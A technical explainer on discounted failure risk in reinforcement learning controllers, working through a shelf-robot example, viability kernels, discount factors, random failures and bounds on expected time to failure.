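# Discounted failure risk in reinforcement learning controllers

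## Controllers, return and failure states

Discounted failure risk is a number that measures how badly a controller does at avoiding failure. A controller is a rule that chooses a machine's next action from its current situation. The score is near 1 if the machine fails at once, close to 0 if it fails late, and exactly 0 if it never fails. The idea belongs to both reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, and control theory, the older engineering study of how to steer physical systems. Reinforcement learning practitioners commonly deal with safety by subtracting points for crashes, mostly as a rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when this is justified and used the discounted score to answer.

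### A robot on a shelf

Their simplest example is a robot driving on a shelf from which it can fall. Cut the shelf into four cells. Cell 1 lies at the open ledge and cell 4 at the far end, where there is a charging dock. Past the ledge come two cells of air, one above the other, and then the floor, where the robot breaks. (In the paper the robot moves continuously and there is no dock; the cells keep the arithmetic short.)

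The robot's state is the information needed to predict what happens next. Here the cell is enough, but a real robot would also need at least its speed. If the state leaves out relevant information, a dangerous situation can look the same as a safe one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) discusses a storage tank with an adjustable outflow. If the state records only the time step, two tanks at the same step can be in very different danger, because one has had its outlet shut for a while and is nearly full. Adding the past actions or the tank level to the state distinguishes them.

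At each step the robot can move one cell towards the dock, stay, or move one cell towards the ledge. Unlike a fixed list of movements, a controller (usually called a policy in reinforcement learning) assigns an action to every state, including states the designer wants the robot to avoid. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat this feedback from sensing to action as essential for robots that meet unforeseen changes.

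In state x, the controller takes action u(x), and the dynamics function f gives the next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t))). The resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. Without randomness, the starting state and the controller determine the whole trajectory.

### Reward, return and value

The designer describes the task with a reward, a number for each state and action. Suppose every step in the dock earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The return G adds up the rewards along a trajectory and shrinks each one according to how late it comes:

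G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. A robot that starts at the ledge and drives straight to the dock receives rewards of 0, 0, 0, and then 1 at every step after that, so its return is 7.29. Discounting also keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

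In continuous time an integral replaces the sum, and a reward at time t has weight exp(−t/τ). The discount time constant τ is the time it takes for a reward's weight to fall to about 37 per cent. Massiani and colleagues call τ the discount rate, which is a little confusing because a larger τ means slower discounting. For a time step of 1, γ = exp(−1/τ), so interpreting γ requires knowing how long a step lasts. On a drone, according to Gammelli and colleagues, the trajectory planner runs at about 10 updates a second and the flight controller often at around 200. If both use γ = 0.99, τ is about ten seconds for the planner but only half a second for the flight controller. A small τ makes the optimal controller short-sighted, though a late reward can still dominate if it is large enough.

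The value function V gives, for each state, the best return that any controller can achieve from there. It satisfies a one-step relation, the Bellman recursion:

V(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + γ·V(f(x, a)) ]

The best return from a state equals the reward for the best next action plus the discounted best return from wherever that action leads. On the shelf, the dock's value must satisfy V = 1 + 0.9·V, so it is 10. Cell 3 is one step away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cell 2 has value 8.1 and cell 1 has value 7.29, the same figure as before, but found without summing an infinite series.

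If the next state is random, the recursion still holds with V(f(x, a)) replaced by the average of V over the possible next states. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning (2024)* explains that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to a guess at V converges to the optimal value function, and that choosing the maximising action in every state then gives an optimal controller. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this recursion because single steps of experience are enough to improve the estimate. The same methods apply to a safety score defined as a discounted sum, which is a good reason to define it that way.

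### Failure, and the states before it

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the robot, it is the floor. Massiani and colleagues treat failure as final, so a system that reaches the failure set moves to a dead-end state and stays there.

Failure is usually easy to define but harder to avoid. The obvious rule, which forbids any action whose next state is a failure, does not work because it can take effect too late. At the ledge, the rule allows the robot to drive off because the next state is the upper air cell, not the floor. It also allows every action in the upper air cell, since they all lead to the lower one. In the lower air cell, every action leads to the floor, so the rule forbids them all, but the robot hits the floor anyway. The robot had not yet failed while it was in the air, but failure was unavoidable once it left the shelf.

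In viability theory, a branch of mathematics about staying inside constraints over time, the viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one controller avoids failure forever. Every other state is unviable, meaning that the system fails within finite time whatever the controller does. In the shelf example, the kernel consists of the four shelf cells, and both air cells are unviable. The ledge cell belongs to the kernel because the robot could stop there, even if a particular controller would drive it straight off. Safety, unlike viability, depends on which controller is used.

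*A Learnable Safety Measure (2019)* uses a toy spaceship with five numbered states to illustrate that a state can be safe even if it is a dead end for the task. State 5 is the crash. In state 4, the ship has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. States 1, 2 and 3 are all viable, even though the ship can never get back from state 3 to states 1 or 2.

If someone knows the dynamics and can list the states, the kernel is easy to compute. *Beyond Basins of Attraction (2018)* describes a trimming procedure:

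1. Keep every pair of a state and an action that does not fail immediately.
2. Delete each pair that leads to a state with no pairs left.
3. Repeat the deletion until nothing changes.

In the shelf example, the lower air cell starts with no pairs because all its actions hit the floor. The first pass deletes every pair of the upper air cell, and the second deletes the action that drives off the ledge from cell 1. Cell 1 survives because it has two other actions, and the next pass changes nothing. A controller that uses only surviving pairs on the shelf is safe, meaning that it never enters the failure set from any viable state. The definition doesn't restrict what the controller does in the air cells, because they aren't viable.

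Step 2 is difficult for real machines because it requires knowing the outcome of every action in every state. Massiani and colleagues remark that the viability kernel is rarely known accurately. An engineer can see a crash but may see no sign of the earlier moment when it became unavoidable. A practical safety score therefore has to be based on the failures themselves.

Definitions vary between papers. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, allow controllers that choose actions at random, and count a state as viable if some controller avoids failure from it with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a fixed number of steps. This is a much weaker property, because a state can qualify even if failure is certain just after the last counted step. The same paper uses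 "safe state" for any state outside the failure set, which would include the state of the robot in mid-air, and notes that some safe states inevitably lead to failure.

### Two meanings of risk

Of these terms, "risk" causes the most confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) found that one large group of researchers uses it to mean the spread of the return. In a random system, the same controller gets different returns on different runs, and a cautious designer may dislike this variation. The survey repeats Heger's example of two controllers. Leaving aside a small term that both share, the first has an average return of 311 and the second 310, but in the worst case the first gets only 44 while the second still gets 310. A designer who cares about spread will choose the second despite its slightly lower average. Designers commonly formalise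 this preference by maximising the average return minus a multiple of the return's variance.

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering a designated error state, regardless of the return. Discounted failure risk also concerns the failure event, but it gives more weight to early failures than to late ones.

Low variance in return does not imply few failures. In the shelf example, a robot that drives off the ledge on every run earns the same return every time, so the variance is zero and failure is certain. The same problem can arise in a system with randomness. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a tank with random inflow that feeds a distillation column. The tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, but the column works best at an outflow of 0.8, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the chosen outflow and 0.8. A controller that always chooses 0.8 earns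 a return of exactly 0 on every run, which is the best possible, even though it ignores the tank level.

The paper's parameters are enough to estimate how often that controller lets the tank exceed its limit. The level starts at 0.4, and heavy inflow over the first four steps raises the average level to 0.74, just under the limit. The inflows have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are strongly correlated from one step to the next, which gives the level at that point a standard deviation of about 0.019. The tank is therefore over its limit at that point on roughly 30 per cent of runs.

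Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch with a parameter that ranges from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Changing the parameter had little effect on what the algorithm learned, as expected, because the parameter responds to variation in the return and the best controller's return doesn't vary.

If a designer put the overflow into the reward, failures would show up in the variance. But García and Fernández point out that variance treats a surprisingly good run as just as bad as a surprisingly poor one, and that it can understate rare but severe events, which are often the ones safety engineers worry about most.

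### When the reward makes failure worthwhile

With the reward of 1 per step in the dock, the shelf robot is safe without a penalty for falling, because falling brings no reward and being in the dock brings a lot. Massiani and colleagues observe that, in general, when a sparse reward is given only for success and success is reachable, the optimal controller avoids failure without such a penalty.

Designers seldom use a reward that simple, because a program may take very long to find a reward given in only one place. Suppose the designer wants the robot to hurry, and sets the reward to −1 for each step on the shelf outside the dock and 0 everywhere else. From the ledge, driving to the dock gives a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Driving off the ledge gives a return of −1, because the robot spends one step on the shelf and receives 0 from then on. The optimal controller therefore drives off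 the ledge. Failure prevents any further rewards, which raises the return when those rewards would have been negative.

The shelf example in *Safe Value Functions* has an even more perverse reward, which rewards the robot while it falls. A similar reward can arise by accident. The same paper models a satellite that earns a reward for being near the right orbital distance, whatever its speed, so it also earns the reward while passing through that range on its way to a crash.

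When moves are noisy, maximizing even a sensible reward can increase the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki built a six-by-six grid in which a move goes astray with probability 0.21 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. One of the two goals lies next to the error states. The controller with the highest return averaged 0.46, against 0.442 for the controller with the lowest probability of failure. However, the highest-return controller had two ordinary cells where the probability of failure exceeded the 13 per cent limit that Geibel and Wysotzki had set, while the other controller had none.

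The designer wants the safe controller with the highest return, but optimizing the task reward alone selects the controller with the highest return whether or not it is safe. The natural fix is to add a penalty for hitting the floor. But the robot receives that penalty three steps after it chooses to drive off the ledge, so discounting reduces the penalty's effect on that choice.

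## How a discounted failure signal measures time to failure

Suppose the shelf robot receives a failure signal of 1 when it hits the floor, three steps after it chooses to drive off the ledge. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of that signal at the time of the choice is 0.9³ = 0.729. This value depends only on γ and the delay, so anyone who knows γ can calculate the delay from it. Discounted risk is this discounted value, used to measure how soon a controller fails.

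### The definition in discrete time

Let the failure signal c(x) be 1 if the state x is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. For a system without randomness that starts in state x and follows controller u, Massiani and colleagues define the discounted risk as

ρ(x, u) = c(x(0)) + γ·c(x(1)) + γ²·c(x(2)) + …

This is the formula for the return with the failure signal in place of the reward. After failing, the system moves to the dead-end state, which lies outside the failure set, so the signal is 1 at most once. Let T be the time to failure, the first step at which the system is in the failure set. Every term except the one at step T is zero, which leaves

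ρ(x, u) = γ^T

A robot that always drives towards the ledge has a risk of 0.656 in cell 2, 0.729 in cell 1, 0.81 in the upper air cell, 0.9 in the lower one and 1 on the floor. A robot that drives to the dock has a risk of 0 in all four shelf cells, because T is infinite. Both robots have the same risk in the air, because actions have no effect there.

The risk also satisfies a one-step relation like the one for the return:

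ρ(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))·γ·ρ(next state)

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this relation to switch a robot to a backup controller when failure looks likely. The factor 1 − c(x) ends the count at the first failure. The method uses a signal of 0 or 1 because designers can provide it more easily than a graded cost. A crash detector is enough to produce the signal, and discounting adds the information about delay.

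Their method also uses separate discount factors for the risk and the return. Massiani and colleagues use the same factor for both, which makes it easy to subtract a multiple of the risk from the return. If the risk's discount factor were 1, the risk would no longer depend on when failure happens. In a system without randomness, every controller that ever fails would score 1.

### Reading the time from the score

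Taking logarithms of ρ = γ^T gives the time to failure:

T = ln ρ / ln γ

With γ = 0.99, a risk of 0.5 corresponds to about 69 steps to failure. The same risk with γ = 0.9 corresponds to between 6 and 7 steps, so readers need the discount factor to convert a risk into a time.

| Time to failure (steps) | Risk, γ = 0.9 | Risk, γ = 0.99 | Risk, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
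| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

The discount time constants for the three columns are about 9.5, 99.5 and 999.5 steps, so the risks on the table's diagonal are all close to 0.37.

The discounted risk distinguishes between early failure times much better than between late ones. With γ = 0.99, ten extra steps always multiply the risk by 0.904. The risk therefore falls from 0.904 to 0.818 between 10 and 20 steps, but by only about 0.000004 between 1,000 and 1,010 steps. This matters when the risk is estimated. If the estimate is too low by 0.01, a true time of 10 steps comes out as about 11, and a true time of 300 steps as about 323. At 1,000 steps the risk is far smaller than the error, so the estimate can't distinguish the controller from one that never fails. A designer who cares about failures 1,000 steps away needs a γ closer to 0.999.

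### An early version: balancing a pole

The idea of discounted failure risk is older than the term. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins describe a pole-balancing problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson studied in 1983. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The controller learns only from a "failure signal", which it receives when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of its track. Barto, Sutton and Watkins point out that the algorithm that learned from this signal can predict a discounted sum of any observable signal, not just of rewards.

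*Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) used a signal of −1 when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart was more than 2.4 metres from the centre, and 0 otherwise. One neural network learned to predict the discounted failure signal from the current state, while another chose each push on the cart. A rise in the prediction towards 0 indicated that failure had become rarer or more distant, so the system made the latest push more likely in future.

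Anderson set γ to 0.9, which is very low for this task. Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps on average, and a fall 12 steps away has a weight of 0.28. The better of his two systems averaged 120,000 steps per attempt. A fall that far away has a weight with more than 5,000 zeros after the decimal point, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 0. The prediction can only have been informative in the last few dozen steps before a fall, but apparently that was enough for the system to learn to avoid getting that close to one.

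*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the same task. With a reward of −1 at failure and 0 at all other times, the chapter relates the return to −γ^(K−1), where K is the number of time steps before failure. The exponent is K − 1 because the textbook does not discount the first reward after an action, so the return is −1 when failure comes on the next step (K = 1). Discounted risk is γ in that situation because it discounts from the current state. With K = T, the textbook's return is therefore −ρ/γ. Anderson's learning rule has the same offset as the textbook, since it pushes the prediction one step before a fall towards −1. "Steps before failure" could also mean only the steps that the pole survives, in which case the exponent would be K.

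An offset of one step hardly matters when γ is 0.99, but it can matter a lot when γ is small. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one viable state, one failure state and γ = 0.1. A controller that goes straight to failure has a risk of 0.1. But the example applies the penalty one step later, on the transition from the failure state to the dead-end state, so the penalty's weight is 0.01. A penalty of 10 therefore lowers the controller's return by 0.1. It would lower the return by 1 if it were multiplied by the risk instead.

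The textbook chapter also mentions a positive version of the task, with a reward of +1 for every step without failure and no discounting. The return is then the number of steps until failure, and it is infinite for a controller that balances the pole forever. Discounting those rewards makes the total finite. If the system survives steps 0 to T − 1, the total is

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)

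The total discounted reward for survival rises whenever the discounted failure risk falls, so rewarding survival ranks controllers in the same order as penalizing failure, provided that both use the same γ and the reward has no other terms.

### Charging once or repeatedly

So far each failure has cost 1, once. A programmer could just as naturally leave the broken robot on the floor and add 1 at every step that it spends there. The sum is then

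γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = γ^T/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the risk is 100 times as large if every step on the floor counts as it is if failure counts only once, so failure after 100 steps gives a risk of 36.6 instead of 0.366. For a fixed γ the order of controllers stays the same, but a given risk threshold has a different meaning. If the designer accepts a risk of at most 0.1, the system has to survive until step 230 when failure counts once, and until step 688 when every step on the floor counts.

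In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues move the system to the dead-end state as soon as it fails, and they state the value of the risk as γ^T in their continuous-time notation. The paper is easy to misread because they also call the failure set absorbing, meaning that the system cannot leave it, and in discrete time their failure signal is 1 throughout the set. Those two statements alone would give γ^T/(1 − γ). Thananjeyan and colleagues are more explicit. They end each run at the first violation and treat this as a move to an absorbing state that satisfies the constraint, where no further cost can arise.

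In the textbook's continuing version of pole balancing, someone sets the pole upright after each fall and the step count continues. The return then also depends on when later falls happen, which can change how controllers rank. Suppose the pole starts off leaning, and γ = 0.99. Controller A drops it at step 60 and every 20 steps after that. Controller B drops it at step 50 and never again. If only the first fall counts, A has the lower risk, 0.547 against 0.605. If all falls count, A's total is about 3.0 and B's is still 0.605. Counting only the first failure is the right choice when that failure ends everything, as with a crashed satellite. For a machine that people can pick up and restart, this measure leaves out every later failure.

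### Continuous time needs a point mass

In continuous time, the obvious step is to integrate the discounted 0-or-1 failure signal:

∫ exp(−t/τ)·c(x(t)) dt

This doesn't work if the system enters the dead-end state the moment it fails. The signal is then 1 only for an instant, which adds nothing to the integral, so every controller would score 0, including one that crashes immediately.

The remedy is to charge a total of 1 in a shorter and shorter time. Start with a charge at rate 1/ε that lasts from T to T + ε. Its discounted value is

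exp(−T/τ) · (τ/ε) · (1 − exp(−ε/τ))

With τ = 10 seconds, the factor after exp(−T/τ) is 0.952 for ε = 1 second and 0.995 for ε = 0.1 seconds. It approaches 1 as ε shrinks to nothing. In the limit the whole charge sits at the single moment T. Mathematicians call such a charge a unit point mass, and it gives

ρ(x, u) = exp(−T/τ), and therefore T = −τ·ln ρ

A robot that falls after 5 seconds has a risk of exp(−0.5) = 0.607 when τ is 10 seconds.

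Massiani and colleagues write the point mass as a "Dirac distribution" on the failure set, after the physicist's notation for an infinitely narrow spike with area 1. The spike has to be in time, because their result contains no factor for the speed of impact. If the spike were in space, at the height of the floor, integrating along the trajectory would divide the result by that speed, because a faster robot spends less time passing through the spike. A robot that hit the floor twice as fast would have half the risk.

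They also assume that trajectories are continuous and that the failure set contains its boundary. This guarantees that a system that fails has a first moment of failure, which is where the point mass is placed. If only heights below the floor counted as failure, and not touching the floor itself, a robot sinking through the floor would have no first moment of failure.

If the system stays in the failure set and the failure signal continues, an ordinary integral is enough. The integral runs from T to infinity and equals τ·exp(−T/τ). Unlike the risk that counts failure only once, this total has units of time. If τ is in seconds, the total is the discounted number of seconds spent in failure, and it can be as large as τ.

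### Changing the time step

A discrete-time risk counts steps, but a designer usually cares about seconds. If a step lasts Δ seconds, a failure at step N happens NΔ seconds after the start. For the discrete risk γ^N to equal exp(−NΔ/τ), the discount factor has to be

γ = exp(−Δ/τ)

The relation in *Safe Value Functions*, γ = exp(−1/τ), is the case Δ = 1.

Suppose the drone from earlier, whose planner updates 10 times a second and whose flight controller updates 200 times a second, crashes after 5 seconds. With τ = 10 seconds, the planner needs γ = 0.99005 and the flight controller needs γ = 0.9995. The crash comes at step 50 for the planner and step 1,000 for the flight controller, and both risks are 0.607. If an engineer uses γ = 0.99 for both, the same crash gives a risk of 0.605 for the planner but 0.00004 for the flight controller, which makes the flight controller look extremely safe.

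The discount factor for a new step length is the old factor raised to the ratio of the new step length to the old one. For example, a factor of 0.99 at 10 updates a second becomes 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, at 200 updates a second.

Adjusting γ for the update rate isn't enough if every step in the failure set adds a charge. Even with the correct γ in each case, the drone's total is about 61 at 10 updates a second and 1,213 at 200, because charges accumulate 20 times as fast after the crash. Multiplying each charge by the time step Δ corrects the totals to 6.10 and 6.07, close to the continuous-time value τ·exp(−T/τ) = 6.07.

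Sampling also delays the recorded time of failure by up to one step, which lowers the risk by at most a factor of γ. This reduction is under 1 per cent for the planner and much less for the flight controller. The error can be larger if the system can enter and leave the failure set between two samples, for example when a robot arm briefly exceeds a force limit. The discrete signal then stays at 0 and the risk omits the failure, unless the software keeps a record of the violation until the next step.

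## Discounted risk when the system is random

Drones meet gusts, motors skip commands, and some controllers choose their actions at random. The same controller, started in the same state, can then fail early on one run and never fail on the next, so the time to failure T is a random number. The discounted risk becomes the average of γ^T over all possible runs:

ρ(x, u) = E[γ^T]

E stands for expectation, which weights every outcome by its probability. Runs that never fail contribute 0, because γ^T shrinks to 0 as T grows. Massiani and colleagues use this expectation in one example, where the controller picks an action at random. They leave random dynamics to future work, but the same definition applies.

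Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model a common source of randomness, which is that a controller's commands sometimes misfire. An action may not happen at all, or it may "stick" and happen twice. Suppose the shelf robot starts in cell 2, has to visit the ledge cell once, and then drives to the dock. Its move towards the ledge sticks with probability 0.01. If that happens, the robot travels two cells instead of one, ends up in the air and hits the floor at step 3. Otherwise it never fails. With γ = 0.9, its risk is

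0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0 = 0.00729

Without randomness, a risk of 0.00729 would mean failure after about 47 steps. This robot instead fails either at step 3 or not at all, and the average doesn't show this. In a random system, the same risk can come from a small chance of early failure or a large chance of late failure.

The one-step relation survives with an average on the right-hand side:

ρ(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))·γ·E[ρ(next state)]

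### Failing before a random clock stops

The expected value of γ^T is also an ordinary probability. Suppose a clock, independent of the robot, ends the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. Let N be the last step the run reaches. The run reaches step k only if it continues k times in a row, so P(N ≥ k) = γ^k.

A failure at step k happens before the run ends if N is at least k. Because the clock is independent of the robot, the two probabilities multiply, and adding up over all possible failure times gives

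P(T ≤ N) = P(T = 0) + γ·P(T = 1) + γ²·P(T = 2) + … = E[γ^T]

The discounted risk is the probability that the system fails before the clock ends the run. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives off the ledge is certain to hit the floor three steps later, so its discounted risk is 0.9³ = 0.729, the probability that the clock is still running by then.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove this identity for the discounted chance of reaching a safe region before failing. The same proof works with the failure set as the destination. The earlier *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same clock to interpret a discounted chance of reaching a target. It points out that a small discount factor γ makes the clock short, which is a problem if the system is unlikely to reach the target that quickly. Similarly,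 when measuring failure risk, a small γ gives little weight to failures that take a long time to happen.

As γ approaches 1, the clock runs longer and the risk approaches the probability of ever failing, which is Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted definition of risk.

With γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average, counting step 0. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* gives the general formula, 1/(1 − γ), and calls the result an effective horizon. The length of a run varies widely around this average, with about a 10 per cent chance of stopping before step 10 and a 5 per cent chance of still running at step 300.

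Designers can use the clock to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process sampled hourly, with a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ must satisfy γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. With γ = 0.99, the same clock would run for about four days on average. Common values of γ in reinforcement learning can therefore give far too short a horizon for a machine that has to run for years.

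The clock is a good model only if the real end of the run doesn't depend on what the system does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. For example, a robot that drives fast may drain its battery and stop early, but a constant γ gives it the same chance of stopping at each step as a slow robot. Adding the battery level to the state fixes this, because the model can then end the run when the battery is empty.

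In continuous time, a clock that stops at a constant rate of 1/τ is still running at time t with probability exp(−t/τ), which is the usual discount weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers the case where the designer is unsure of the rate. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, a common distribution over positive numbers, the average weight falls much more slowly than an exponential. In the simplest case with the same average rate, the weight is 1/(1 + t/τ). At t = 10τ this is 0.09, against 0.00005 for the exponential. Uncertainty about how long a machine will run is therefore a reason to give late failures more weight. However, this weight does not shrink by the same factor at every step, so the simple one-step relation no longer holds.

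Discounted risk needs only one value per state because its deadline is random, and the time left until that deadline has the same distribution however long the system has been running. A fixed deadline requires a separate set of values for each number of remaining steps. Bacci and Parker, for example, compute the probability of failing within k steps from one state using the probabilities for k − 1 steps from the next states. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) handles the same difficulty by adding the remaining time to the state, which lets standard reinforcement learning methods estimate the probability.

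### A constant chance of failure

The simplest random failure is one with the same probability h at every step. Suppose the system is working now. On the next step it fails with probability h, and otherwise it is back in the same position. The one-step relation becomes

ρ = γ·(h + (1 − h)·ρ)

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = γh / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the risk is 0.00099/0.01099, or about 0.090.

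The formula's denominator equals (1 − γ) + γh, the probability that in a given step either the clock stops or it keeps going and the system fails. The risk is the share of this probability that comes from failure. In the example, the clock stops about ten times as often as the system fails, so failure comes first about one time in eleven. In continuous time, with failures at a constant rate λ, the same reasoning gives a risk of λ/(λ + 1/τ).

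If the chance of failure per step, h, is much smaller than 1 − γ, the risk is roughly proportional to h, so halving h almost halves the risk. At γ = 0.99, the risk is then about 99 times h. If h is much larger than 1 − γ, the risk is close to 1, and halving h barely reduces it.

A system with a 0.001 chance of failure at each step is certain to fail eventually, after 1,000 steps on average. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) identifies this build-up as a weakness of controllers that limit risk only over the next moment. When noise has no upper limit, a controller can keep the system inside its safe region with high probability at every moment, yet the risk of failure can still grow large over a long run.

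The discounted risk depends mainly on the early part of that build-up. About 67 per cent of the 0.090 comes from failures in the first 100 steps, although fewer than 10 per cent of runs fail that early. A controller that always failed at step 1,000 would have the same average time to failure but a risk of only 0.00004.

The formula also shows that Massiani and colleagues' example with one viable state and γ = 0.1 is ambiguous. For a controller that chooses failure with probability θ, the paper gives the risk as γθ, which is 0.01 when θ = 0.1 and so equals the example's limit. The value γθ is correct if the controller draws once at the start and keeps the result. If the controller draws again at every step, θ takes the place of h in the formula, and the risk is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, slightly over the limit.

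### Drifting towards or away from failure

Many machines fail gradually, as noise moves them erratically towards a limit. The standard model for this is Brownian motion with drift, in which a position changes at an average speed while continuous random jitter pushes it back and forth.

Suppose a robot drives alongside a drop, and let x be its distance from the edge in metres. The distance grows by μ metres per second on average, so the robot steers away from the edge if μ is positive and drifts towards it if μ is negative. Random jitter adds σ² square metres of variance to x each second. The robot fails when x reaches 0.

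The discounted risk satisfies a differential equation, which follows from the one-step relation for a very short step dt. Over that step, the discount multiplies the future risk by 1 − dt/τ. The average change in position is μ·dt and the average squared change is σ²·dt. Expanding ρ around x and keeping only the terms proportional to dt leaves

(σ²/2)·ρ″(x) + μ·ρ′(x) − ρ(x)/τ = 0, with ρ(0) = 1

The primes denote derivatives with respect to x. The boundary condition holds because a robot at the edge has already failed. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) states the general result for random processes of this kind, whose rules don't change over time.

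To solve the equation, try ρ(x) = exp(−kx). This works if σ²k²/2 − μk − 1/τ = 0, a quadratic equation with one positive and one negative solution. The negative solution would make the risk grow without limit as the robot moved away from the edge, which is impossible for a probability. The positive solution gives

ρ(x) = exp(−kx), with k = (μ + √(μ² + 2σ²/τ)) / σ²

To fall from two metres away, the robot first has to come within one metre and then cover the last metre. The clock is memoryless, so both stages have the same chance of finishing before the clock stops. The risk at two metres is therefore the square of the risk at one metre, which explains the exponential form. *Levy Processes* uses the same result, with an exponential clock that marks the process's first sudden jump. Insurance mathematics, as in the work of Gerber and Shiu, applies the same transform to the time of ruin, when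 an insurer's reserves first fall below zero.

Taking τ to infinity removes the discount. If the robot drifts towards the edge or has no drift, k goes to 0 and the probability of ever failing is 1 from any distance. If it steers away, k goes to 2μ/σ² and the probability of ever failing is exp(−2μx/σ²). *Extreme Events for Fractional Brownian Motion with Drift* (2019) obtains this probability by adding up the probability of first reaching the boundary over all times.

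For a robot that starts one metre from the edge, with σ² = 0.1 and τ = 10 seconds, the results are:

| Average drift | Discounted risk | Chance of ever failing | Expected time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s towards the edge | 0.481 | 1 | 10 seconds |
| None | 0.243 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 m/s away from the edge | 0.065 | 0.135 | infinite |

In the middle row, a robot without drift is certain to fall, but its expected time to failure is infinite because it sometimes wanders very far from the edge before returning. An infinite expected time to failure therefore doesn't prove that a controller is safe, or even that it has a chance of never failing.

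The rows also differ in how fast the risk approaches its undiscounted limit. With τ = 1,000 seconds, the robot that steers away has a risk of 0.134, close to its limit of 0.135. When this robot fails, it usually does so early, before the drift has carried it to a safe distance. The robot without drift has a risk of 0.868, still well below its limit of 1, because many of its falls happen very late.

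Jitter can also raise the risk without changing the average time to failure. A robot that moved towards the edge at a steady 0.1 m/s would always fall after 10 seconds, so its risk would be exp(−1) = 0.368. With jitter, the average is still 10 seconds but the risk is 0.481.

### From risk to expected time to failure

Discounted risk is higher when the failure step T varies than when the controller always fails at the average step. This is because γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so early failures raise the risk by far more than late failures lower it. For example, if a controller fails at step 100 on half of its runs and at step 1,900 on the other half, it fails at step 1,000 on average. At γ = 0.99, the early failures contribute half of 0.366 to the risk and the late ones contribute almost nothing, so the risk is 0.183. If the controller failed at step 1,000 every time,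 the risk would be 0.00004.

Jensen's inequality states this in general. For any function that curves upwards, as γ^T does, the average of the function is at least the function of the average:

E[γ^T] ≥ γ^E[T]

Taking logarithms to base γ reverses the inequality, because γ is less than 1. The result is a lower bound on the expected time to failure:

E[T] ≥ ln ρ / ln γ

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* derives this bound for a learned safety filter, a program that corrects a controller's dangerous actions. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, which ends the run. A run that fails at step T has a return of (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ), so the filter's value is (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − γ). The paper writes the bound in terms of this value, and substituting ρ gives the version above. The paper also counts entering a situation that its learned model of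 the system can't predict reliably as a failure, so the bound applies to whichever comes first, an actual failure or such a situation.

The right-hand side is the formula that gave the exact time to failure in a system without randomness. In a random system it gives only a minimum, and the minimum can be far too low. The controller with h = 0.001 has a risk of 0.090, which guarantees an expected time to failure of about 240 steps. The true figure is 1,000. The gap widens as the controller improves:

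| Chance of failure per step | Risk, γ = 0.99 | Guaranteed expected time (steps, rounded) | True expected time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 460 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 690 | 100,000 |

The risk falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the guarantee grows by at most about 230 steps, because it depends on the logarithm of the risk. A larger γ tightens the bound. For h = 0.001, the guarantee rises to 693 steps at γ = 0.999 and to 953 steps at γ = 0.9999.

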